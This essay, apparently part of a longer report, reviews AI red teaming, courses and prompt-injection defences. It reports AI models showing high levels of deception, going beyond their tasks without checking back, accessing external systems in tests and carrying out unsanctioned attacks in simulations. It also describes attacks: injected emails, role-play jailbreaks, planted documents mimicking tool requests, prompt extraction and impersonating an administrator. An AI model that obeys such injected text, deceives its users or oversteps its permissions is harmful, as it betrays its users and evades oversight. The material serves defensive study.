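An exercise starts with an agreement about what the testers may attack and what damage they should try to cause. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI red team chooses its targets by asking what harm a product could do in the setting where people will use it, then working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause that harm. A model that summarises patient records therefore needs different tests from the same model in a creative-writing tool.

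In their example, a tester playing a scammer sends an email containing a prompt injection, which makes an email-summarising assistant show the user a malicious link. Anyone who clicks it might install malware or give away data. The testers then record who the attacker would be, how to reproduce the attack, which weakness made it possible and what damage it could do. Developers especially need the steps to reproduce the attack, because without them they can't check whether their fix works.

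Microsoft describes both the attack and the fix in one of its cases. The red team found that an AI application for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and use it to reach the service's internal resources. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the damage from similar flaws. The AI model played no part in this weakness, so testers who only chatted with the model would have missed it.

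In a retest, the testers repeat the attack after the repair. Against ordinary software, one attempt may be enough. But an AI model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack may fail by luck. If an attack used to work 10% of the time, the repair did nothing and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts in a row will fail is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The testers would need 29 failed attempts to bring this below 5%. They should also reword the attack, in case the developers blocked only the version in the report.

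### Flaws that stayed open

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests of weapons that the military was developing between 2012 and 2017. Testers found flaws that could endanger the weapon's mission in nearly all the major programmes that had undergone operational testing. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and controlled it fully within a day.

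One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but nobody had implemented it, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, the testers exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

The auditors picked out these two examples and had less reason to choose tests in which the old attacks no longer worked, so 5% isn't a typical repair rate. Still, teams in the early build-break-fix contests also left most valid bug reports unrepaired, although they could recover points by fixing them. The first programme shows that a flaw can stay open even when people know about it and know how to fix it, so teaching its engineers more about attacks might have made no difference.

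Some delays have good reasons. Officials at one programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months because a change to one component can disrupt others. A bad patch that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft. Some weapons can also receive updates only at a particular location.

Other officials doubted the results, complaining that testers had received more information about the system than a real attacker would have. The testing organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers don't face the same limits on time and money. Most assessments GAO reviewed lasted days or weeks, and one team had 41 hours, whereas a determined adversary could spend years. Testers in a hurry also look for the easiest way in, so a programme that fixes everything in their report may still have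 flaws that nobody looked for.

The number of findings is a poor measure of progress. If a red team finds 20 flaws, the developers fix five, and a second team with half as much time finds ten, a manager could report that flaws had fallen by half. But 15 of the original 20 attacks would still work.

The military tests also revealed problems with how people used the systems. One team made no attempt to hide, and the operators still didn't notice it. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. In a third test, the detection software correctly flagged the intrusion, but it was always "red", so the operators had stopped paying attention.

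A developer could apply a lesson from that last result to any product, including an AI assistant that asks for approval so often that users click "yes" without reading. But this kind of learning is hard to confirm. If the operators catch the same attack next time, they may just recognise it, so the testers would have to try a different one.

### Who receives the findings at an AI company

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Its job is only to identify risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop the fixes. This division of work lets specialists test many products, but it probably limits what developers learn, because the people who attack a product don't build the next one. The separation may be greater in public attack competitions, where attackers might never meet the developers.

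Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report what share of the findings the product teams fixed. Of the five cases they describe in detail, only the one about video processing ends with a repair. Their account is good evidence that red teams find real weaknesses in AI products, but much weaker evidence of how much safer the products became.

Some findings are also hard to act on. Developers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a tester gets a model to produce something harmful, nobody may know how often this would happen to other users, why it happened or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may not even agree that the output is harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts describing people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times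 and labelled the images by hand. This let them measure how often each gender appeared, but someone still had to decide what rate was acceptable.

Some problems can't be fixed completely. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that better training and filters make attacks harder but don't rule them out, so the practical goal is to make attacks not worth the effort. A repair can also introduce a new problem, so Microsoft alternated between red teaming and repair over several rounds for its Phi-3 language models. A single round of testing and repair can't catch problems that the fixes create.

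A finding that alarms one group may be a low priority for another, even if developers could fix it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on what different groups want from red teaming. Developers often care most about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and about results they can reproduce, while policy teams focus on regulation and the company's reputation. Users may worry more about harms they have experienced themselves, such as a model misgendering them.

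The researchers also interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate sets of red-teaming prompts. They concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who would use a model, in what context and through what kind of interaction. This could make red-teaming results less useful to someone building an application. A builder who learns that a model fails on 4% of hostile prompts (an invented figure) still doesn't know whether her refund assistant needs an approval step.

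Another obstacle is that red teaming often comes only after development has finished. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan's assumptions early, and that testing only what a company has already built misses this purpose. They would have red teams start by asking whether a product needs AI at all. GAO's auditors likewise concluded that adding security late is harder and more expensive. Developers may also learn more from an early exercise, because they can still use what they find out.

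### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Test results sometimes reach people with the power to act on them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and users expected it in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

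These tests look for bad behaviour by the model itself, with or without an outside attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that month for the model's predecessor, lists tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids deceiving users about its coding work. One test uses a broken search tool, presumably to see whether Astra admits that it couldn't search. The UK's AI Security Institute and the safety organisation Apollo Research also ran evaluations.

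The cancellation kept a model with known problems away from the public, and it didn't depend on anyone teaching developers to attack AI systems. OpenAI had made a similar decision in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and tightened network access and permissions. Developer training might still help a company design better tests or avoid such failures, but neither episode shows that it does.

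Cancelling a release also doesn't repair the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that OpenAI would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. OpenAI released one successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", so the company was still testing for at least one form of deception. To find out whether OpenAI had solved the problem, researchers would have to give both models the same tests, including some the developers had not seen during training. Without those unseen tests, researchers couldn't tell whether the newer model had improved only on familiar ones.

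Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but objects to a private company making that decision. Some users responded by promising to switch to models from its rival Anthropic, which shows that such a decision can lose a company customers. He also points to a UK AI Security Institute report which found that GPT-6 Astra, a model already available to the public, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Worrying test results can therefore keep one model off the market while another stays available.

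### Testing for show

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys recent cases and research and argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", precautions that look reassuring but do little to protect anyone. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones.

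An unrepaired flaw doesn't prove that a company wasn't serious. Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations needn't address every risk a red team identifies, and it can be reasonable to leave a minor flaw alone if someone has weighed the risk. Feffer and Sinha concede that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed list of open flaws would help attackers. However, a company could safely publish how many serious flaws its testers found, how many it fixed and how many of the original attacks still worked in a retest.

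Jackson expected some people to dismiss the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation as a way to attract investors and publicity. He replied that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The news also came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, which was an awkward time to lose a new model. Giving up a planned release is a much bigger sacrifice than announcing a red-team exercise, so it is better evidence that the company takes its test results seriously. But outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's account of what the tests found.

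## AI red-teaming courses and competitions

AI red-teaming courses try to teach the same person to attack a product and to fix it, whereas in a professional red-team exercise specialists attack the product and other people fix it. Universities, training companies and security vendors offer these courses. Many courses have students defend an AI system as well as attack one, but very few providers have checked whether students get better at defending.

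### What the courses teach, and to whom

NobleProg, a commercial training company, has a course for people who build applications on AI models that requires no machine learning background. Students start with a badly designed application in which an agent has too many permissions and the prompts contain secrets. They move the secrets elsewhere, cut the agent's permissions, add approval steps and write automated attack tests. At the end, they have a more secure application and have assessed it themselves against OWASP's list of risks.

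Other courses are mainly for security staff. In May 2026, EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, ran online sessions in which participants attacked AI systems, built controls to stop those attacks, and tried the same attacks again. Caltech trains company teams of security engineers, architects and others responsible for AI systems. On the second day of the course, they practise restricting an agent's tools and requiring human approval. Some of these people advise developers but don't build the product, so their training can make it safer only if the developers follow their advice.

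Learn Prompting, which provides the course that CISA lists, also offers a certificate through a 24-hour practical exam in prompt injection, jailbreaking and defence. Finishing the recorded course isn't enough to earn the certificate.

Shorter exercises often focus on a single surprising result. In Zscaler's *Fundamentals of AI Security (EDU-111) Self-Guided Lab*, learners see a model refuse to write phishing material, then comply when they present the request as role-play or training. The tutorial in Reddy's *Words As Weapons* pairs each attack with a fix, starting with an injection that changes the contents of a database. In the *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (AI in Cybersecurity Education, 2026), teachers at a George Washington University summer institute attacked a deliberately weak AI study assistant, then designed similar exercises for their own students.

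### One course from start to finish

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University ran twice in 2024. The course mainly teaches students to use AI for security work, but they first learn to build AI applications and attack them.

A student first compares several models, then builds an application that answers questions from a collection of documents. The application splits the documents into short passages, finds the ones most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Next, she works with agents.

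One of these agents turns plain-English requests into database commands. A user can ask for someone's password hash (a scrambled version of the password) and get it. The agent's tool will run any command, so a user can also ask it to delete the whole table of users, or hide a command inside a username (SQL injection).

The student then works with a more secure version of the agent, which can run only one query, a lookup of a single user. Ordinary code rejects any username with characters other than letters and numbers. Both attacks now fail, however persuasive the request, because the model no longer writes the database command. This is the only fix that Feng and Baker-Robinson describe in detail.

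The repaired agent will still give anyone the password hash of any user they name. The exercise requires this, but it would be a serious flaw in a real product. Many teams in the build-break-fix contests also overlooked protections they hadn't been explicitly told to include. A teacher could use the agent as an example and ask students who should be allowed to make this query.

In the security part of the course, the student attacks applications that other people have built. She injects instructions into a review site, gets commands and web code past agents that don't check their inputs or outputs, jailbreaks models and extracts system prompts. She also uses indirect prompt injection against an agent that can search documents and run commands on a computer. She plants a document that imitates the agent's tool requests. When a user asks an innocent question, the agent retrieves the document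 and runs the command inside it.

Feng and Baker-Robinson identify two faults in this agent: it doesn't clean up the text it retrieves, and its command tool doesn't check its input. But they don't describe students fixing either fault, or attacking and repairing the document application they built earlier. The course moves on to using AI for tasks such as analysing malicious software. So students have seen one good repair, but the published curriculum doesn't require them to design one. The paper also doesn't report what students learned.

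### What competitions measure

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Players had to make AI systems reveal protected information or misjudge something, such as the priority of a support ticket. They didn't have to repair anything. Of the 504 people who registered, 213 solved the easiest of the 11 challenges and 74 solved the hardest.

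The paper reports a success rate of about 98% on the easiest challenge, but only among the 217 "active" players, who each solved at least one challenge. That figure excludes anyone who tried and solved nothing. Among everyone who registered, the rate was 42%, so the rate among people who tried must lie between the two.

Active players typically captured their first flag about 19 minutes after opening a challenge, and half of them solved at least ten challenges. Either the early challenges were very easy or many players already knew the tricks. The contest didn't test players beforehand, so we can't tell from its records how much anyone learned in those ten days.

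Bozdemir and colleagues also conclude that players found it easier to manipulate a model's judgement than to extract data from it, with average success rates of 82.5% and 74.6%. However, only two challenges tested manipulation, and the nine that tested extraction included the hardest one. Without that challenge, the average for extraction rises to about 77%, based on the published solve counts. The choice of challenges could easily explain the remaining gap.

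A larger study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), compared attacks by hand with automated ones, in which a program sends many variations of an attack. It covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a free practice site, between February 2024 and March 2025. When users tried some automation on a challenge, they eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. They used automation in only about 5% of cases.

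Much of this advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, and fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The initial rules for sorting sessions also favoured automation. They labelled any session with ten attempts or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries would usually count as a manual failure. Users also chose whether to automate, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled to begin with.

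A few failed attacks are weak evidence that an application is safe. On one challenge, 311 users made 55,201 attempts and only 14 succeeded. A developer who spent an afternoon attacking that application by hand would probably have decided it was safe. Courses for developers should therefore include automated testing, as NobleProg's does.

### How instructions affect what people find

An organiser can influence the results of a red-teaming exercise through the instructions given to attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. Some instructions only told the attacker to get the AI to misbehave. Others named a risk, defined each harm it covered or supplied worked examples of attacks.

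The researchers then tested different instructions in a simulation with no human participants. They took instructions written for people from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions to attack five target models, producing 22,500 attacks. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

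| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Naming a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Naming a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Naming a specific harm | 17.3% |

The effect of examples looks large, but the researchers didn't test it by adding or removing examples. Some of the five original sets of instructions had examples and others didn't, so other differences between the sets could explain the result. The same is true of definitions. The researchers did deliberately vary the level of detail, but the differences were smaller and depended on the subject. Attacks involving physical harm succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, while those involving psychological harm succeeded most often with the most specific instructions.

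An AI attacker might copy an example closely, while a person might get bored with it and try something else. A higher success rate doesn't mean that the attackers explored more widely. Starting a class with a worked example may help beginners succeed but leave everyone trying variations of one trick.

People's professional backgrounds also affect how they approach red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners trained in language processing thought of it in terms of familiar classification tasks, whereas another participant saw it as a difficult exploration problem. If a course only asks students to make a chatbot say something offensive, they may never think to check whether it can issue a refund.

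### What the evaluations found

Many evaluations ask students how they felt about the lesson. OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader* is an interview with a university teacher who had students try to trick an AI into giving them good marks. The students said the assignment helped them think like hackers. This is evidence that they liked it, but not that they could protect a grading system.

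Heverin's *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom* describes 12 students at an American girls' school who tried to get past the safeguards of several models in the autumn of 2025. Their average confidence that they could do this rose from 1.08 to 4.75, apparently on a five-point scale. That isn't surprising after several weeks of practice at something most of them had never tried. Heverin was also their teacher, so the students may have wanted to give encouraging answers. The question covered only their confidence in attacking models, not in fixing anything.

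Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues (2026) also tested knowledge in *SecureAI*. They ran evening workshops where AI practitioners attacked models and built defences in some sessions and studied topics such as privacy and bias in others. Several exercises covered attacks on the model itself, which makes them more relevant to people who train models than to people who build applications on them.

Only 5 of the 26 people who enrolled in the 12-workshop version completed it, compared with 11 of 30 for a six-workshop version. The example at the start assumed that 80% of developers would complete their training. If only 11 in 30 did, and the other invented shares stayed the same, training would remove about four of the 100 weaknesses rather than eight.

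On 15 questions about AI security, participants in the shorter version averaged 20% before the workshops and 56% afterwards. But 19 people took the first test and only five took the second, and the paper doesn't compare those five with their own earlier scores. The averages would look the same if nobody had learned anything, provided that the five had scored 56% from the start and the other 14 about 7%:

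(5 × 56 + 14 × 7) / 19 ≈ 20

This is an extreme case, and the five probably did learn something. But the real gain could be much smaller than 36 percentage points. The evaluator also noticed that some participants didn't know how to unzip a file, and two of the five gave the lab instructions the lowest possible rating for clarity.

Students can learn to name attacks without carrying any out. In *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) asked 244 students in a Virginia Tech computer science course about the security risks of language models at the start and end of a semester. The course covered the subject through lectures and reflection. By the end, fewer students said they didn't know, and some mentioned prompt injection, which nobody had at the start. The final survey came weeks after the last security lesson, so at least some of the learning had lasted.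 Without a control group, the researchers can't tell how much students picked up elsewhere. Still, a fair test of an attack course would compare it with lectures like these rather than with no teaching.

None of these studies tested what students could build. The nearest evidence comes from *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the online game Tensor Trust that used records from June 2023 to February 2024. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, then tried to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply.

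Players who returned within a week of an attack breaking their defence changed that defence 78% of the time. After a change, the success rate of near-copies of the attack against that player fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders over the same period. This comparison helps rule out other explanations, such as the attack becoming less effective against everyone.

Players could therefore repair a defence after seeing it fail, but they may not have understood the underlying weakness. Chen and colleagues grouped attacks by how similar their wording was. When a research assistant examined 30 pairs of texts that fell just short of the cut-off for being grouped together, 73% of the pairs used the same technique. A player could have blocked one text and remained vulnerable to the same technique worded differently. Some players may also have solved the problem by switching to a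 different model, which counted as a change of defence.

Players also learned how to attack from being attacked. When an attack beat them, they used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks they hadn't received. Most of them were already active attackers. Players could copy an attack word for word, so a successful attack is poor evidence that they understood why it worked.

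| Outcome | Evidence from AI courses, contests and games | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Favourable comments in OpenAI's interview, mixed ratings in Nazari and colleagues | None |
| Confidence | Large rise in Heverin's class | None |
| Challenges solved | Bozdemir and colleagues, Mulla and colleagues | None without training |
| Knowledge | Gains in Nazari and colleagues and in Nizamani and colleagues | None |
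| Security of something the student built | No data from courses; repaired defences in Chen and colleagues | Other players, not chosen at random |
| Security of a deployed product | No data | None |

Searches for classroom evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found no AI red-teaming course that had a control group or tested students again months later.

### When the lesson goes out of date

A developer can remember everything from a course and still be wrong, because models and defences have changed since she took it. Reminders help people who have forgotten a lesson, but they could do harm if the lesson is out of date. To tell the two problems apart, a researcher could give former students both the original exercise and a current one of similar difficulty. Those who failed the original would have forgotten the material, while those who passed it but failed the current one would probably have outdated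 knowledge.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI security courses lose their value, but the exercises can change within months. During the 400 days that Mulla and colleagues studied, Crucible changed the models behind some of its challenges, sometimes because the old ones had been retired. In Tensor Trust, 78% of attacks on other players targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and the popularity of particular attack strategies rose and fell over time.

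The exact wording of an attack probably becomes outdated fastest, since a supplier can make it useless by updating the model. The planted document in the Portland State course depends on the format that one kind of agent uses to request tools, so it might not work on an agent that uses another format. The design mistake behind the attack should stay relevant longer, because letting text from an untrusted document reach a tool that can run any command is dangerous in any format.

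The repair to the database agent should also stay effective over time, because it limits what the application can do regardless of the model's output. Deep and colleagues likewise found that a filter in application code worked while defences that relied on the model failed. Tensor Trust players practised writing instructions for a model to follow, so the skill they were learning may not protect a real product.

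When a new model resists the attacks in a course's exercises, teachers who keep using the old model may lead students to believe that attacks are easier than they now are. If teachers switch to the new model, the attacks may fail and students may conclude that the problem has been solved. Teachers could avoid this by telling students to assume that an attacker already controls the model and asking what damage the application would let the attacker do, an exercise that would still work after the next model came out.

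## Which weaknesses in AI systems a trained developer can remove

Training can make a product safer only if the trained person controls a decision that affects its safety. Developers who learn about SQL injection can usually remove that weakness from their own code, but learning about prompt injection only helps them limit the damage, because they can't remove the weakness from the model they build on.

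### Why SQL injection has a repair

SQL injection works because the application joins its own command to whatever the user typed, such as a customer's name, and the database has no way to separate the two. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the placeholder, so it treats whatever the user typed as a name. The developer doesn't need to recognise attacks, because the repair works for any input. A teacher could explain this and have students fix a vulnerable program within an hour.

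Prompt injection has no equivalent repair. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. In both attacks, a system treats an attacker's data as instructions. A database processes instructions and data differently, so a developer can repair SQL injection by enforcing that separation. But a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and predicts which token (a word or part of a word) comes next, so the developer can't guarantee that it will never obey instructions in a stranger's email.

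David C concludes that the usual defences can only make attacks less likely to succeed. Developers can mark which text is data, suppliers can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and filters can look for suspicious phrases. All of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that an attacker may always be able to trick into misusing its authority. Developers should therefore limit what a tricked model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do without a language model.

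Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, reach a similar view from the history of computer security. Engineers dealt with SQL injection and similar attacks by changing how programs handle text, since getting better at spotting malicious input had not been enough. This was possible because SQL has a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, report broad agreement among specialists that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. This judgement is about current models, and someone may yet invent one that keeps instructions and data apart.

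Even an easy fix can take a long time to spread. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010. He attributes the later decline to better defaults and approaches, which followed a decade of break-ins. If he is right, teaching developers the fix was not enough to solve the problem.

### What the developer of an email assistant can decide

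Suppose a developer is building an assistant for a small law firm. It reads incoming messages, searches the firm's mailbox and sends emails. A stranger sends the firm a message with a hidden instruction to find a confidential contract and send it to him. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar assistant and helps to show what each of the developer's options would achieve.

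Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction telling a law firm's AI assistant to send out a contract. A trained developer could start by limiting the assistant's permissions. If it can only write drafts, the instruction can at worst produce a bad draft, but the lawyers have to send every email themselves. She could instead let the assistant reply only to people already in the conversation. It then couldn't send the contract to a new address, but it could still send it to the stranger, who is part of the conversation.

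David C recommends a stricter rule, under which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. The stranger isn't allowed to search the firm's mailbox, so the assistant can't search it either while it handles his message. This stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from searching old emails to answer a client's question, which may be the main reason the firm wanted an assistant.

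A developer can also have the assistant commit to a plan before it reads anything from outside. If a lawyer asks it to send today's schedule to a colleague, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that colleague. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, although it can change what the email says. However, the assistant struggles with tasks in which the next step depends on what it finds. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that even a harmless error, such as a missing software component, can break a fixed plan.

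The developer could also separate the untrusted text from the model that acts. One model reads the stranger's email and has no tools. A second model chooses the actions, and it can pass along the first model's output without reading it. The hidden instruction therefore never reaches a model that can search or send. However, the first model may write the text of a reply, so the attacker can influence what the reply says.

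This separation takes more engineering and more computing. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, an elaborate design of this kind, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also exchanged nearly three times as much text with the model. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

Ordinary code can check an email for unknown recipients, links, account numbers or invisible characters before it goes out. An attacker can't persuade the code to ignore its rules, as they might a model, but the code can only look for things the developer has defined. It might catch a bank account number but miss a reworded summary of a confidential contract. It will also block some legitimate emails, and someone has to keep the rules up to date.

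Finally, the assistant could ask a lawyer to approve each email. A careful reader would notice a strange recipient or an odd request, though probably not data hidden in invisible characters. Approval is quick on a desktop computer and much harder through a voice interface. It also depends on the lawyers staying alert. If the assistant sends 50 emails a day and one in 10,000 is malicious (invented figures), the lawyers will approve about 200 days' worth of harmless emails for every malicious one, and may have stopped reading them by the time it arrives.

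Requiring approval only for emails that leave the firm would mean fewer requests. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that internal emails can also do harm, for instance by telling a colleague to ignore a security alert. They recommend combining several designs, since no single one is likely to be enough.

### How well the defences hold up

A developer might buy a defence, or choose a model with one built in, instead of redesigning her assistant. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that several such defences worked less well than their creators had reported. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, train the model to ignore injected instructions. Their creators had tested them mainly with one injected sentence, while Jia and colleagues used many. On a scale where 1 means that the model carried out the attacker's tasks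 perfectly, attacks adapted to SecAlign scored 0.46 on one set of tasks and 0.88 on another. Against StruQ, they scored 1.00 on both.

The defended models also got worse at ordinary work. On one set of tasks, the original model scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. The models were small and are now old. The researchers ran the most powerful attacks on only 50 cases from one set and 25 from the other.

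Detectors try to spot an injection before the model acts on it. One detector, PromptGuard, flagged 89% of the harmless texts in one set as attacks. Another, Attention Tracker, raised no false alarms but missed 69% of the attacks in one set, and all of them once the researchers adapted the attacks to it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same on a larger scale. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their methods to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task. Fixed attacks rarely worked against it, while adapted ones succeeded more than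 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. A course in which students test a defence against only a few stock attacks could teach them to trust it too much.

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, also recorded how long each defence lasted in their test of ways to protect secrets in a system prompt. Each round had ten attacks.

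| Defence | Rounds before nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Putting security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Checking the output in ordinary code | Not in 500 |
| All of these together | Not in 500 |
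| All of these except the output check | Not in 500 |

Security rules at the start and end of the prompt looked strong at first. In the first 25 rounds, only 0.4% of attacks got anything out of the model, and what they got was not serious.

The output check deserves less credit than its perfect record suggests. It blocked responses that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted only such responses as leaks, so it would have blocked almost anything the test could count. A response that encoded a password, or spelled it out letter by letter, could have passed the check without being counted as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The last row of the table also complicates their conclusion that defences can't rely on the model. Without the output check, the combined defences let only 23 of 5,000 attacks extract anything, and the severity scores were too low for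 any of it to be a complete secret.

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. If the assistant needs a password to reach the mail server, ordinary code can hold the password and make the connection. The model can't reveal a password it never received, so a trained developer can remove this weakness completely.

The evidence on defences outside the model is mixed for AI agents. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which uses rules in code to control which tools an agent may use and how. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, they tested only one small model and one template for that attack.

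*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less favourable results for Progent and CaMeL. The researchers adapted both to their own test and tried them on five models, and neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also made the agents 64–75% less useful on three of the four models where this was measured. With 200 attempts per condition, the test could have missed a fall of several percentage points in the attack success rate, and the researchers limit their conclusion to their own versions of the two designs. Results may differ between studies because much depends on how well someone writes the rules for a particular product, a skill a course could teach.

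The only added defence that clearly helped in *INFUSE* was Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. But Nasr and colleagues had already beaten it 96% of the time with adapted attacks.

Tests can also understate how much a defence reduces an assistant's usefulness. Xiang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the test used for the CaMeL figures, require an agent to change its plan or rules along the way. An assistant with a fixed plan may therefore lose more usefulness in a real office than the fall from 84% to 77% suggests.

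### What the model supplier can change

Application builders depend on suppliers to make the model itself harder to trick. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model of the same name to attack other models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a simulated exercise not used in training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of direct attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

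On the hardest indirect attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI ran these tests itself, and GPT-Red produced many of the attacks, so the tests could miss kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, which suggests that its resistance extends beyond GPT-Red's methods, but those attacks were written against older models.

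A low success rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred attempts would be:

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The real figure was much lower, so some targets were probably far harder to attack than others. But the stranger in the example can easily send the law firm a hundred emails, so the developer still has to limit what the assistant can do when one of them works.

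GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The agent's builder could probably have prevented this without a better model, by having ordinary code check who was requesting a price change before making it.

Developers who train models can work on the weakness itself, but practice in writing attacks by hand may be less useful to them than it was a year ago. In a 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people collectively beat the defences in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. In OpenAI's 2026 test, which used different scenarios, GPT-Red found substantially more successful attacks than people had. Someone still has to choose the situations the automated attacker trains on, and experience of attacking real products could help.

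### Whether people check the code AI writes for them

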